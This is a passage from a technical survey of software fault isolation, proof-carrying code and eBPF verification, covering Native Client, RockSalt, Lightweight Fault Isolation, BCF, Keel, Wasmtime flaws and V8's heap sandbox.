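Although these slowdowns were modest, browsers moved to WebAssembly. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) gives three reasons why the industry moved away from checking machine code: developers had to modify compilers and assemblers, x86 instructions were irregular, and processor makers did not provide complete, up-to-date, machine-readable specifications. A WebAssembly module can also run on any family of processors, unlike a machine code module, which is tied to one.

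WebAssembly required a larger trusted base. LLVM, the compiler framework behind several of the fastest WebAssembly engines, has more than two million lines of code and, according to Yedidia, hundreds of known bugs that make it produce wrong machine code. Cranelift, a smaller alternative, has about 200,000 lines but produces slower programs. In *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021), Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues still considered Native Client the fastest implementation of software fault isolation. They also built a checker for one WebAssembly compiler's machine code, removing that compiler from the trusted base. Yedidia objects that such checkers are more complex than his own and tied to a particular compiler.

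### RockSalt and the proof of a checker

Native Client's checker decodes instructions and enforces the rules in the same code, so it is hard to tell exactly which instructions it allows. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) replaces it with a smaller checker and proves the new design correct in Coq, a proof assistant.

The proof needed a mathematical definition of what x86 instructions do, and none existed for the instructions that Native Client uses. Morrisett and colleagues wrote a model that can decode more than 130 instructions and defines the effects of more than 70. To check the model, they compared it with a real processor on over 10 million executed instructions and later tested it on random byte sequences. Their first attempt to prove that no sequence of bytes decodes to two different instructions failed because they had copied one bit of a rare instruction incorrectly.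 The tests with compiled programs had missed this mistake. The model leaves out floating-point arithmetic, interrupts and programs with several threads.

RockSalt sorts instructions with three tables, which Coq generates from short descriptions of the permitted byte patterns. One table matches instructions that don't jump, another jumps to fixed addresses, and the third a mask followed by its jump. The checker rejects everything else. After reading the code, it checks that an instruction begins at every fixed jump target and at every 32nd byte.

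In the proof, the machine is in a safe state when the segment registers have their original values, the code is unchanged and the processor is at the start of an instruction that the checker recognised. From any safe state, an accepted program reaches another safe state after one instruction, or after two if those are a mask and its jump. The program therefore reads and writes only its own data and never leaves its own code, except through the permitted entry points to the host.

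The checker is about 80 lines of Coq, and the version meant for use is under 100 lines of C plus the tables. It checked an artificial program of about 200,000 lines in 0.24 seconds. Google's checker took 0.90 seconds, though it also handled floating-point instructions. An earlier system for ARM by Zhao and colleagues produced a separate proof for every program and needed about two and a half hours for 300 instructions. Morrisett and colleagues avoided separate proofs by proving the checker itself correct once, which took about 10,000 lines of proof.

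The proof covers only the Coq version. Morrisett and colleagues translated that version into C by hand and tested the result against Google's checker on more than 2,000 generated programs. The two always agreed, but a mistake in the translation could still have gone undetected.

### Lightweight Fault Isolation

Yedidia returned to machine code with Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), designed for ARM64, the 64-bit version of ARM. Every ARM64 instruction is four bytes long and starts at an address that is a multiple of four, so no instruction can start inside another.

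Each sandbox is a region of 4 GiB (2³² bytes) that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB. The lower 32 bits of an address give the position within the region, and the upper 32 bits are the same throughout. Two reserved registers keep accesses inside:

- `x21` holds the start of the region, and no instruction may change it.
- `x18` holds the address the program wants to use. Only one form of instruction may change it: `add x18, x21, wN, uxtw`.

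In this instruction, `wN` is the lower 32 bits of any register `xN`, and `uxtw` makes the processor treat them as a non-negative number. The instruction adds that number to the start of the region, so the result is always inside the region, whatever the upper half of `xN` contained. If the region starts at `0x500000000`, the address `0x700001000` becomes `0x500001000`.

In the password function, suppose `x0` holds the address of the guess and `x3` holds the counter `i`. An ordinary compiler can load a byte of the guess with a single instruction:

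```
ldrb w4, [x0, x3]
```

The LFI checker rejects this instruction because `x0` could contain anything. In the basic scheme, the load becomes:

```
add  x9, x0, x3            compute the address of guess[i]
add  x18, x21, w9, uxtw    force it into the region
ldrb w4, [x18]             load the byte
```

A program can jump directly to the last instruction without doing any harm, because `x18` always holds a permitted address. ARM64 can also add the start of the region during the load itself, which saves an instruction:

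```
add  w22, w0, w3
ldrb w4, [x21, w22, uxtw]
```

As in WebAssembly, a read past the end of the guess can still reach the stored password.

An eight-byte load from the last address in the region would read seven bytes past its end, so the host leaves unmapped zones around the region, as Wahbe and colleagues did. Yedidia's original layout uses 48 KiB zones and fits about 65,000 sandboxes into one address space. A sparser layout leaves 4 GiB unmapped on each side.

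The zones also often make it safe to use the stack pointer without a mask. An instruction that loads a value from the stack and then moves the pointer by a small amount may leave the pointer just outside the region. A series of such instructions can't carry the pointer across the zone into the host's memory, because the processor stops the program at the next load from the unmapped zone.

A separate tool of about 1,500 lines rewrites the output of an ordinary compiler in this way, and the host doesn't have to trust it. The core of the checker is 300 lines of Rust, not counting the instruction decoder. The checker processes about 34 megabytes per second, compared with 3 for a WebAssembly validator that Yedidia ran on the same laptop.

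LFI slowed programs by an average of 6.4% on the laptop and 7.3% on a cloud server when it confined both reads and writes. Leaving reads unconfined reduced the slowdown to about 1%. On the seven benchmark programs that also ran under WebAssembly, LFI's average overhead was less than half of WebAssembly's. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) presented LLVM support for the technique, and LLVM's documentation now includes it as a way to isolate existing C and C++ libraries.

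### Testing every permitted instruction

Early versions of LFI's checker were unsound because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways its developers had not expected. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) therefore set out to prove that the current checker accepts no dangerous instruction.

The current checker is a whitelist: a program may contain any permitted instruction, in any order. This means that each instruction can be verified by itself. The verification rests on an invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every instruction. In the sparse layout it has four parts:

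- `x21` holds the start of the region.
- `x18` and the stack pointer hold addresses in the region or at most 128 MiB outside it, where memory is unmapped.
- The processor is running an instruction inside the region.
- `x30`, which holds return addresses, points into the region or to one of three entry points of the runtime, the host's program that manages the sandbox and handles requests such as opening a file.

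Sotoudeh and Yedidia had to prove two things about each permitted instruction, assuming the invariant holds before it runs. The instruction cannot successfully access memory outside the region, and afterwards either the invariant holds or the sandboxed program has stopped. Together, these proofs show that no sequence of permitted instructions can access memory outside the region. The proof of WebAssembly's preservation theorem uses the same reasoning.

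An ARM64 instruction has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran all of them through the checker. For each instruction it accepted, they translated the instruction's effects from a formal specification of ARM64 into logical formulas and used an automatic solver to search for a starting state in which the instruction would break the rules. They had to write only the invariant by hand, which is about 20 lines long. The computation took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each layout, sparse and dense. They found gaps in LFI's written specification but no bugs in the checker.

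The result assumes that the ARM specification, the solver and the software that connects them are correct. Sotoudeh and Yedidia disabled parts of the specification dealing with atomic instructions, which threads use to coordinate access to shared memory, because their tools could not process them. They did not verify the runtime.

A mistake in the runtime can defeat the sandbox even if the checker is perfect. Kolosick and colleagues give the example of a browser that calls an isolated library to draw text. The browser keeps the address of its screen buffer in a register and relies on that register being unchanged when the library returns. A hostile library can put a different address there, and the browser then copies the library's output to that address, even though the library never accessed memory outside its sandbox. The runtime has to prevent this by saving the browser's registers before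 the call and restoring them afterwards.

### Why the check is so simple

Each of these checkers accepts only code in a restricted format, which compilers rarely produce unless someone has adapted them or added a tool that rewrites their output. The designers made the property easy to certify by choosing a format that lets the checker judge a small piece of code without knowing what the rest of the program does. That piece was a short stretch of instructions in 1993, at most a mask and its jump in Native Client, and a single instruction in the current LFI. The producer's tools insert the masks, which slow the program by a few per cent.

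LFI's designers removed some optimisations so that the checker could examine each instruction alone. The 2024 version let the compiler omit some masks on the stack pointer if a later instruction in the same stretch was certain to catch a bad address, so the checker had to look ahead for that instruction. Sotoudeh and Yedidia report that removing these optimisations had little effect on speed. LFI for 64-bit x86 still needs sequences of several instructions, and there are too many permitted combinations to test one by one, so the ARM64 proof has no x86 equivalent yet.

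## When can a shipped proof replace run-time checks?

The masks in a sandbox slow a program by a few per cent, and they still let a read run past the end of the guess into the password. A host can avoid both drawbacks if the producer sends a proof that every memory access in the program is in bounds. Necula and Lee introduced this technique, called proof-carrying code, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They designed it for programs that users install in an operating system's kernel, where a bad write can corrupt the whole machine.

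### From a policy to a formula

The host first publishes a safety policy with three parts:

- The precondition lists what the host guarantees when it calls the program, such as which addresses are readable.
- A fixed procedure turns any program into a logical formula, called its verification condition. If the precondition implies this formula, the program never makes a forbidden access.
- A set of axioms and inference rules determines which steps a proof may contain.

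In Necula and Lee's example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A process may install code that reads both words of its own entry, but the code may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the code with the address of the tag in register `r0`. If rd(*a*) means that address *a* is readable, wr(*a*) that it is writable, and m(*a*) is the word stored there, the precondition is:

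rd(r0), and rd(r0 + 8), and if m(r0) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8)

The program below adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. The procedure starts at the last instruction and works backwards, computing what must be true before each instruction for the rest of the program to be safe. A load adds the requirement that its address is readable, and a store adds the requirement that its address is writable. When an instruction assigns a value to a register, the procedure replaces the register with that value in the requirements already collected.

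| Step | Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | return | nothing |
| 6 | store `r0` at `r1` | wr(r1) |
| 5 | if `r2` = 0, go to step 7 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 4 | `r0` := `r0` + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 3 | `r2` := m(`r1` − 8) | rd(r1 − 8), and if m(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 2 | `r0` := m(`r0` + 8) | rd(r0 + 8), and rd(r1 − 8), and if m(r1 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
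| 1 | `r1` := `r0` + 8 | rd(r0 + 8), and rd(r0 + 8 − 8), and if m(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8) |

The producer must prove that the precondition implies the last row. The precondition already contains everything the proof needs except one fact from arithmetic, that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0.

When the program arrives, the host recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If an attacker has changed the code, the formula will usually be different and the old proof will not match. If the proof still matches, the altered program is safe too. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a notation in which a proof is valid exactly when it passes a type check. Their checker was about five pages of C and checked this example's proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

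### The packet filter experiment

A packet filter is a program that selects which incoming network packets an application receives. Necula and Lee's policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to that scratch memory, and jump only forwards. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

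| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

After this check, the filters ran at full speed. The usual method at the time, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as it ran, which took about ten times as long. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than versions with software fault isolation, and faster than versions in Modula-3, a type-safe language that checks array bounds at run time. For the TCP filter, the time saved by running faster made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000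 compared with fault isolation. The researchers' network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

The fault isolation versions followed a weaker rule, since they could read anywhere in the 2,048-byte block that held the packet, even beyond the packet's end. But all four filters were short and had no loops, which made their proofs easy to find. The prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help, but it sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic.

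Proofs can also become very large. At a conditional branch, the formula includes the requirements of both continuations, so its size can double with each conditional in a series. Checking may then take an enormous amount of time relative to the program's size, even if the time is modest relative to the proof's size. Necula and Lee did not run into this problem in their examples, but they suggested inserting invariants between the conditionals to split the program into pieces with separate, smaller proofs.

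### What the proof must state about a loop

The backward procedure would never finish on a loop, because it would keep returning to the same instructions. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) therefore requires an invariant at every point the program jumps back to. The procedure stops at each invariant and treats the code between invariants as a separate loop-free program, so one pass over the code is enough.

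The password function needs one invariant. Suppose the host guarantees that *n* bytes are readable from the address `guess` and *n* bytes from the address `password`. At the start of each pass through the loop, the invariant is:

*i* ≥ 0, and the *n* bytes from `guess` and the *n* bytes from `password` are readable

The second part repeats the precondition. This is necessary because the proof for a stretch of code may use only the invariant with which the stretch begins, so whatever later passes need has to be included in it. The checker then tests the invariant in three places:

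- **On entry:** *i* is 0, and the rest of the invariant follows from the precondition.
- **At each access:** the program has just tested that *i* < *n*. Together with the invariant, this means that 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, so `guess[i]` and `password[i]` are among the readable bytes.
- **On each iteration:** the program adds 1 to *i*. Since *i* was less than *n*, the new value is at most *n*, so it cannot overflow and become negative. The two addresses and *n* have not changed.

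If the programmer writes `i <= n` by mistake, the loop's last pass reads `guess[n]`. The precondition does not guarantee that byte is readable, so the producer cannot prove the access safe and the host rejects the program. The correct version never reads past the end of the guess, and its loop test is the only bounds check it needs. Unlike WebAssembly's validation and the sandbox checkers, this method takes the length of the guess from the precondition, so the guarantee depends on the host passing the right addresses and *n*.

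Finding invariants is much harder than checking them. Nishimura (2025), in *Towards Practical Program Verification for the Linux Kernel*, calls writing them for every loop a potential "major stumbling block". One slide shows a loop that sets `a[i]` to zero while `i <= 10`, with 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 10 as part of the invariant. After the last pass *i* is 11, so a checker would reject this invariant even if the array is large enough for the loop to be safe. Necula and Lee considered invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically, and they had to write them by hand when they certified a network checksum routine with 39 instructions. The proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version.

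A producer who cannot prove that an access is safe can insert a bounds test before it, which makes the proof easy. A proof can therefore replace some of a program's run-time checks and leave others in place.

### Typing rules inside the policy

Invariants are easier to find if the property is type safety. Necula's 1997 example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list for an ML program. The loop invariant is only that one register holds a list and another an integer. It serves the same purpose as the type lists in typed assembly language, and a compiler can supply it.

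The proof also needs rules that connect types to memory, which Necula's policy includes as axioms. For example, if *v* points to a pair, the program may read both words, and each has the type given for it. Appel and Felty object that treating the rules as axioms makes them part of the trusted base, so if one is wrong, an unsafe program may have a valid proof. Necula had proved his rules sound, but he did so outside the logic, so the host's checker could not check that proof. The rules also determine how a compiler must arrange values in memory, which in effect ties the host to one language and one compiler.

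Appel and Felty define each type by what it means for memory. In their system, *v* points to a pair of types τ₁ and τ₂ if the addresses *v* and *v* + 1 are readable, m(*v*) has type τ₁ and m(*v* + 1) has type τ₂. Necula's rule follows from this definition. The producer proves the rule as a lemma and the host checks that proof like any other, so a producer who uses a different language can send different types. In 1999, Appel and Felty left programs that change existing data structures for future work, and they could not yet define some recursive types.

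### How Linux searches for the argument itself

Linux also lets users load small programs into its kernel for networking, monitoring and security, without requiring a proof. The programs are in eBPF bytecode, a descendant of the BPF language from the packet filter experiment. The kernel's checker, called the verifier, must itself work out why a program is safe.

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the eBPF verifier first examines the possible jumps and then simulates every path through the program. For each register, the verifier records whether it holds a pointer or an ordinary number, and what range a number lies in. In an example from *SafeBPF* (2024), a program adds two pointers. The verifier treats the result as an ordinary number and rejects any later attempt to use it as an address. When a program tests a number, the verifier narrows the number's range on each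 branch. It also tracks which individual bits have known values.

Ranges do not record how two registers are related, so the verifier rejects some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program writes two lists of function calls, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
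if (usize < 0)
    return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, usize, or a negative number if it fails. The second call starts where the first stopped and may fill only the remaining space. The write can never pass the end of the buffer, because usize + (800 − usize) is always 800. But the verifier records only that the starting position and the length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the write could extend to byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

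After such a rejection, programmers have to rewrite working code until the verifier accepts it. A compiler can also cause a rejection by translating the same source into different but equivalent instructions that the verifier cannot prove safe. An analysis that tracked relations between registers would accept more programs, but it would be slower and would add complex code to a verifier that has already had bugs.

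### Asking an outside solver for a proof

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Hao Sun and Zhendong Su developed, keeps the verifier and asks for a proof only where it fails. Sun (2025), in the patch letter *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, describes the procedure. For the buffer example, it works as follows:

1. The verifier goes back through the instructions that produced the starting position and the length, and records the exact calculation instead of a range. It represents the unknown value of `usize` by a symbol, *s*.
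2. It constructs a formula for a violation, namely that the program reaches the second call and the write goes too far: 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 800 and *s* + (800 − *s*) > 800.
3. The kernel pauses the analysis and sends the formula to a program outside the kernel. There, an automatic solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that no value of *s* makes the formula true.
4. The kernel checks the proof. If it is valid, the verifier continues with the corrected bound.

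Cai and colleagues report that the proof for this example is 33 steps and 852 bytes long. The central step simplifies *s* + (800 − *s*) to 800, and 20 others deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

The kernel has to trust only the verifier and a proof checker of about 5,000 lines, not a solver of this kind, which has more than 500,000 lines. The checker goes through the proof's steps once, in order. Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and 403 passed. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about 3 seconds to check, though most took far less. Cai and colleagues found that 98.6% of certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds to check in the kernel.

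The sample consists of rejected programs, so it doesn't show how often eBPF developers run into the problem. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF in Linux, noticed that many of the failures looked alike and asked which gaps in the verifier they revealed, beyond the three that Sun and Su had described (Starovoitov 2025). If only a few patterns cause most rejections, the developers might extend the verifier to handle them and do without proofs. Sun replied that there were more patterns, some also caused by poor tracking of relations between registers.

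Cai and colleagues also found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker. The checker accepted some steps without checking them, and a forged certificate could make the kernel load an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it sound in the proof assistant Lean. They then ran both checkers on the 1,588 compiled files that Sun had reduced to the 512 programs by removing duplicates. With either checker, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 files and rejected the same 362, so the number of newly accepted programs did not depend on the bugs.

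### Certificates for the whole program

BCF needs a solver while the kernel loads a program. Cai and Nagarakatte's Proof-Carrying BPF avoids this by running a copy of the verifier in the compiler to find the difficult places, then storing the proofs in the program file. In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed replacing the verifier's search altogether with a complete proof sent by the producer. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large and the project ended.

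The newer system in *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts from C code with annotations, such as loop invariants. A tool outside the kernel checks the C program and generates proofs. A compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs together into bytecode, and a small checker in the kernel checks the result. These proofs can be long. In one example from the paper, the solver takes 138 lines to prove that if *x* is at least 0 and less than 100, it is between 0 and 100 after the statement `x = x + 1`.

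VEP can certify that a program accesses memory safely, releases its locks and returns its resources. It can generate some annotations automatically, and Wu and colleagues found that users often needed no others. Complex programs still require manual annotations.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich. The prototype's certificates contain invariants and pointer bounds, and the kernel tests an invariant in the same three places as in the password loop. To keep the checker small, the researchers allow only a fixed set of reasoning steps specific to eBPF. They report that the checker does particularly well on larger programs, where the existing verifier has to explore many paths, but these results are preliminary and the proposal gives no figures.

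| | BCF | VEP | Munich prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a proof | only conditions that the verifier cannot establish | the whole program | the whole program |
| Who finds loop invariants | nobody; the verifier goes through the loop | the programmer, with help from a tool | a tool outside the kernel |
| What the kernel trusts | the verifier and the proof checker | the proof checker | the proof checker |
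| Programs covered | all that the verifier supports | annotated C programs | a subset of eBPF |

The last two systems still need a policy that covers every kernel function a program may call. Fink regards this as a central design problem, because the policy has to change whenever those functions do. BCF avoids most of this work by leaving the rules in the verifier.

Linux does not appear to have adopted any of these systems. Sun submitted BCF in November 2025 as a request for comments, and Starovoitov began his reply with "This is not a review yet." Cai and colleagues tested Keel on a kernel patched with BCF. In Fink's proposal, the kernel still searches for the argument itself, and Fink asks eBPF developers whether a certificate would be useful.

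### Bounding the running time

A proof of memory safety does not guarantee that a program stops, since an endless loop may never make a bad access. Necula and Lee's packet filters always stopped because the policy allowed only forward jumps. Each instruction could run at most once, so a filter's length limited its running time.

Early versions of eBPF were nearly as strict. According to Wu and colleagues, the limit was 4,096 instructions until Linux 5.2 raised it to one million, and Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops. *SafeBPF* adds that the lower limit still applies to users without special privileges. The verifier checks a bounded loop by simulating it one iteration at a time, and the one-million limit applies to the instructions the verifier processes, not to the length of the program. In a log that Sun reproduces, the verifier processed 10 instructions for a nine-instruction program.

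A short loop can therefore exceed the limit. If each pass through the password loop takes eight instructions, the verifier must process about 128 instructions for a 16-byte password. At 125,000 passes, the loop would reach the million-instruction limit, although a processor could run it in about a millisecond. For large tables, Linux 5.13 added a function that goes through the table and calls the program once for each entry, so the verifier doesn't have to simulate every pass.

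A certificate can prove that a loop stops, without simulating it, by naming a quantity that gets smaller. In the password loop this is *n* − *i*. The checker must verify that it is at least 1 whenever a pass begins and that each pass reduces it by at least 1, so there can be at most *n* passes. The proof is the same length for 16 passes as for a million. To limit the running time as well, the policy must also set a maximum for *n* and a maximum time for each pass. Some useful programs have no such quantity. For example, a program that runs its users' scripts may never finish, because a script can loop forever.

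The alternative is metering, in which the host gives the program a budget, often called fuel. The program subtracts from it on every pass through a loop and every function call, and stops when it runs out. Metering works with any loop and needs no termination proof. A tool can insert the subtractions just as it inserts a sandbox's masks, and a checker only has to confirm that they are there. Metering has the usual disadvantages of run-time checks, and in a kernel the program might hold a lock when it stops, so the host has to clean up after it. In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) accept this kind of burden because they consider termination unsuitable for checking in advance. Programmers write kernel extensions in the safe part of the language Rust, and a small runtime handles termination.

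Keel combines metering with proof to protect the proof checker, since an attacker could send a certificate designed to keep it busy. Before reading a certificate, the checker sets time and memory budgets in proportion to the size of the input. It reduces them before every operation whose time or memory use depends on the input. Cai and colleagues proved once, for all certificates, that these budgets keep the checker's time and memory linear in the size of the input. Without the budget counters, checking the ten largest certificates took only 2% less time. No certificate in their collection used up its budget, and the kernel would reject any that did.

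## How far can a cheap checker be trusted?

A checker's verdict covers only part of what happens to a program. Suppose a WebAssembly engine validates the password function, compiles it and runs it. The host can rely on memory isolation only if all of the following are right:

| Stage | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Checker | it accepts only code that follows the rules |
| Compiler | the machine code keeps every bounds check and applies it to the address that the program uses |
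| Runtime functions | a call for a file or a string gives the program nothing beyond its permissions |
| Model of the machine | the processor behaves as the rules and proofs assume |

Native Client and LFI check the machine code itself, so no compiler runs after their checkers. Researchers and maintainers have found serious flaws at every stage.

### Wrong ranges in the eBPF verifier

Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, explain that the eBPF verifier keeps five descriptions of every number in a register. Four are ranges, signed and unsigned, for 32 and 64 bits, and the fifth records which bits are known. For each instruction *f*, the verifier has a rule *g* that turns descriptions of the inputs into a description of the result. The rule is sound if, for all descriptions *A* and *B*:

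if *x* ∈ *A* and *y* ∈ *B*, then *f*(*x*, *y*) ∈ *g*(*A*, *B*)

For example, adding a number from 0 to 10 to a number from 5 to 20 gives a number from 5 to 30. A rule that gave 5 to 29 would be unsound, and an attacker might use the missing value to read one byte past the end of a buffer.

Kernel developers wrote these rules in C without a formal specification. The Rutgers University group built Agni, a tool that translates the C code into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to search for inputs that violate the condition above. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. Later patches written for other purposes had already fixed them.

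Agni also found six rules that were unsound in isolation, for the 64-bit and 32-bit forms of bitwise *and*, *or* and *xor*. These rules sometimes copied an unsigned range into the signed one without checking that the result was a valid range. With 8-bit numbers, the unsigned range from 100 to 200 would become a signed range from 100 to −56, which contains no numbers, because the bits for unsigned 200 represent −56 when read as signed. A clean-up step shared by all the rules kept real programs from triggering the error, but a change to that step could have exposed it.

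The hidden errors also made the proofs slower, because Agni could not analyse a rule separately from the clean-up step. Checking kernel version 4.14 took about 2.5 hours, and checking 5.19 took 36 hours. From version 6.4 onwards, the solver had not finished after weeks. Shachnai and colleagues corrected the six rules so that they could verify each rule and the clean-up step separately. Checking version 6.8 then took less than 30 minutes. Linux developers accepted the corrections, and a few developers use Agni to check new changes. The proofs cover only the verifier's tracking of values. Its handling of pointer types, locks and termination remains unproved.

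Linux developers no longer rely on the verifier to stop a determined attacker. *Rex* describes eBPF's model as non-adversarial, meaning that an administrator installs the programs and the verifier guards against mistakes that would crash or hang the kernel. Linux once let ordinary users load eBPF programs, but the kernel and the major distributions have moved away from this, partly because people kept finding vulnerabilities in the verifier and partly because of Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit instructions the processor runs ahead of time on a guess. Proof-carrying code was meant for programs from untrusted sources, but the eBPF verifier, the most widely used checker of this kind, is now meant for programs from trusted ones.

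### When the compiler checks one address and loads another

Wasmtime is a WebAssembly engine that runs mainly outside browsers. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), its maintainers fixed 12 security flaws in one day, the most they had ever published at once. The two critical flaws were in compilers that translate validated modules into machine code.

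One bug affected Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, on ARM64 processors. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes how the machine code could compute the same address in two different ways, check the first result against the bounds, and then load from the second. The module was valid and the bounds check was present, but the load could still reach outside the sandbox.

The other was in Winch, a newer compiler that users have to select. The flaw let a module read up to 32 KiB before the start of its memory or about 4 GiB after it. The vulnerability database vuln.today attributes it to mishandled 32-bit offsets in 64-bit registers. LFI prevents this kind of mistake by permitting only an instruction that discards the upper half of the register. Neither flaw contradicts WebAssembly's soundness theorem, because the theorem applies to the bytecode.

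Researchers had formally verified the Cranelift rules that translate operations into machine instructions. But the flaw entered those rules in version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. When the maintainers updated it, they found the bug through verification. They had also never continuously tested either compiler with random programs on ARM64, because their service for such tests doesn't support that processor. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, which has historically been the most used combination in production and gets the most scrutiny.

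### Errors in the functions that a program may call

Three of the April flaws were in runtime code that passes strings between components, which are separately compiled parts of a program. The Bytecode Alliance had random tests to check that valid strings arrived correctly, but none that sent invalid strings. The group acknowledges that tests with invalid strings could have found all three flaws.

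A runtime function can also break the host's policy without any bad memory access. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes how a program with read-only access to a file could create a second name for it in a directory where the program was allowed to write, then overwrite the file under that name. Schneider's warning about defining "send" applies here too, because a rule against writing to a file has to cover every way a program can write to it.

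### V8's sandbox and the code around it

Google designed V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, on the assumption that its compilers will have bugs. V8 compiles programs while they run, and an error in its optimisations can produce machine code that corrupts memory. Writing the compiler in a memory-safe language would not prevent this, because the fault is in the code the compiler generates.

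*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) describes Google's response, the heap sandbox. Most of the objects a program can use are in one 1 TiB (2⁴⁰-byte) region, and Google assumes an attacker can read and change everything there. Objects in the region refer to one another by 40-bit offsets from its start, so even a corrupted reference points inside it. To refer to anything outside the region, an object holds an index into a table the attacker can't reach.

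The engine's own code still has to read data from the region, and any such value may be hostile. To test this code, Bars and colleagues built a tool called SbxBrk that simulates the attacker:

1. It runs a JavaScript file that makes the engine use objects in the region.
2. Just before the engine's trusted code reads a value from the region, the tool may flip some of the value's bits.
3. It stores the altered value, so later reads see it as well.
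4. If the change makes the engine run code that earlier tests had not reached, the tool keeps the change and builds on it.

They ran SbxBrk ten times for three days each, with 384 processes at a time, and it found six bugs. They also adapted Google's own JavaScript testing tool to change memory in the sandbox, and it found one bug, which was among the six. When they disabled the fourth step, SbxBrk found no security bugs. Over the whole study, SbxBrk found 19 security bugs, of which Google fixed 17 and classed two as duplicates of known reports. These counts leave out reads beyond the end of a buffer, which Google does not treat as a breach of the sandbox.

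One of the bugs was in a function that sorts arrays. The function read the array's length, read it again to allocate a temporary buffer outside the sandbox, and then sorted the number of elements given by the first reading. An attacker who shrank the array between the two readings could make the function write past the end of the buffer. A programmer who validates each value when reading it can still miss this bug, because it comes from reading the length twice.

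Another bug depended on how the engine was compiled. The code stored a table position in the sandbox and used it immediately afterwards. An optimising compiler will probably keep a copy in a register, which the attacker cannot change. An unoptimised build read the value back from the sandbox, where the attacker could have changed it. Bars and colleagues also compiled V8 with two versions of LLVM from six months apart. Of about 260,000 source lines that read memory, 2.84% produced a different number of reads in the two builds. Most of those differences are probably harmless, but because of them, reviewing the source code is not enough to find every point where hostile data enters.

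### Behaviour that the model leaves out

Every proof about a program relies on a simplified model of the machine. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, argues that attackers can exploit each simplification. If the model omits something the processor does, a program can use it to carry out extra computation and still have a valid proof. Vanegue calls this unintended computation a weird machine. It might use processor flags that the model ignores, or an exception that interrupts a block of instructions halfway through.

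Vanegue's criticism is partly about what he calls proof aliasing, where one proof is valid for two different programs. Necula and Lee accept this deliberately, since any program that matches the proof has the property. Aliasing is therefore harmful only if the policy leaves out something the host cares about. Vanegue considers an ideal system in which each proof fits exactly one program, but it would require different proofs even for programs that behave identically. He recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures. A signature can show who supplied the code and that nobody has changed it since, but this is little help when the host distrusts the supplier.

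A checker's guarantee depends on its model of the machine, and it is hard to be sure that the model is complete. For example, x86 code can contain instructions hidden inside other instructions, which a naive checker's model leaves out. Spectre attacks exploit a similar gap, since most models describe the results of instructions but not the side effects of executing them speculatively, before the processor knows whether they are needed.

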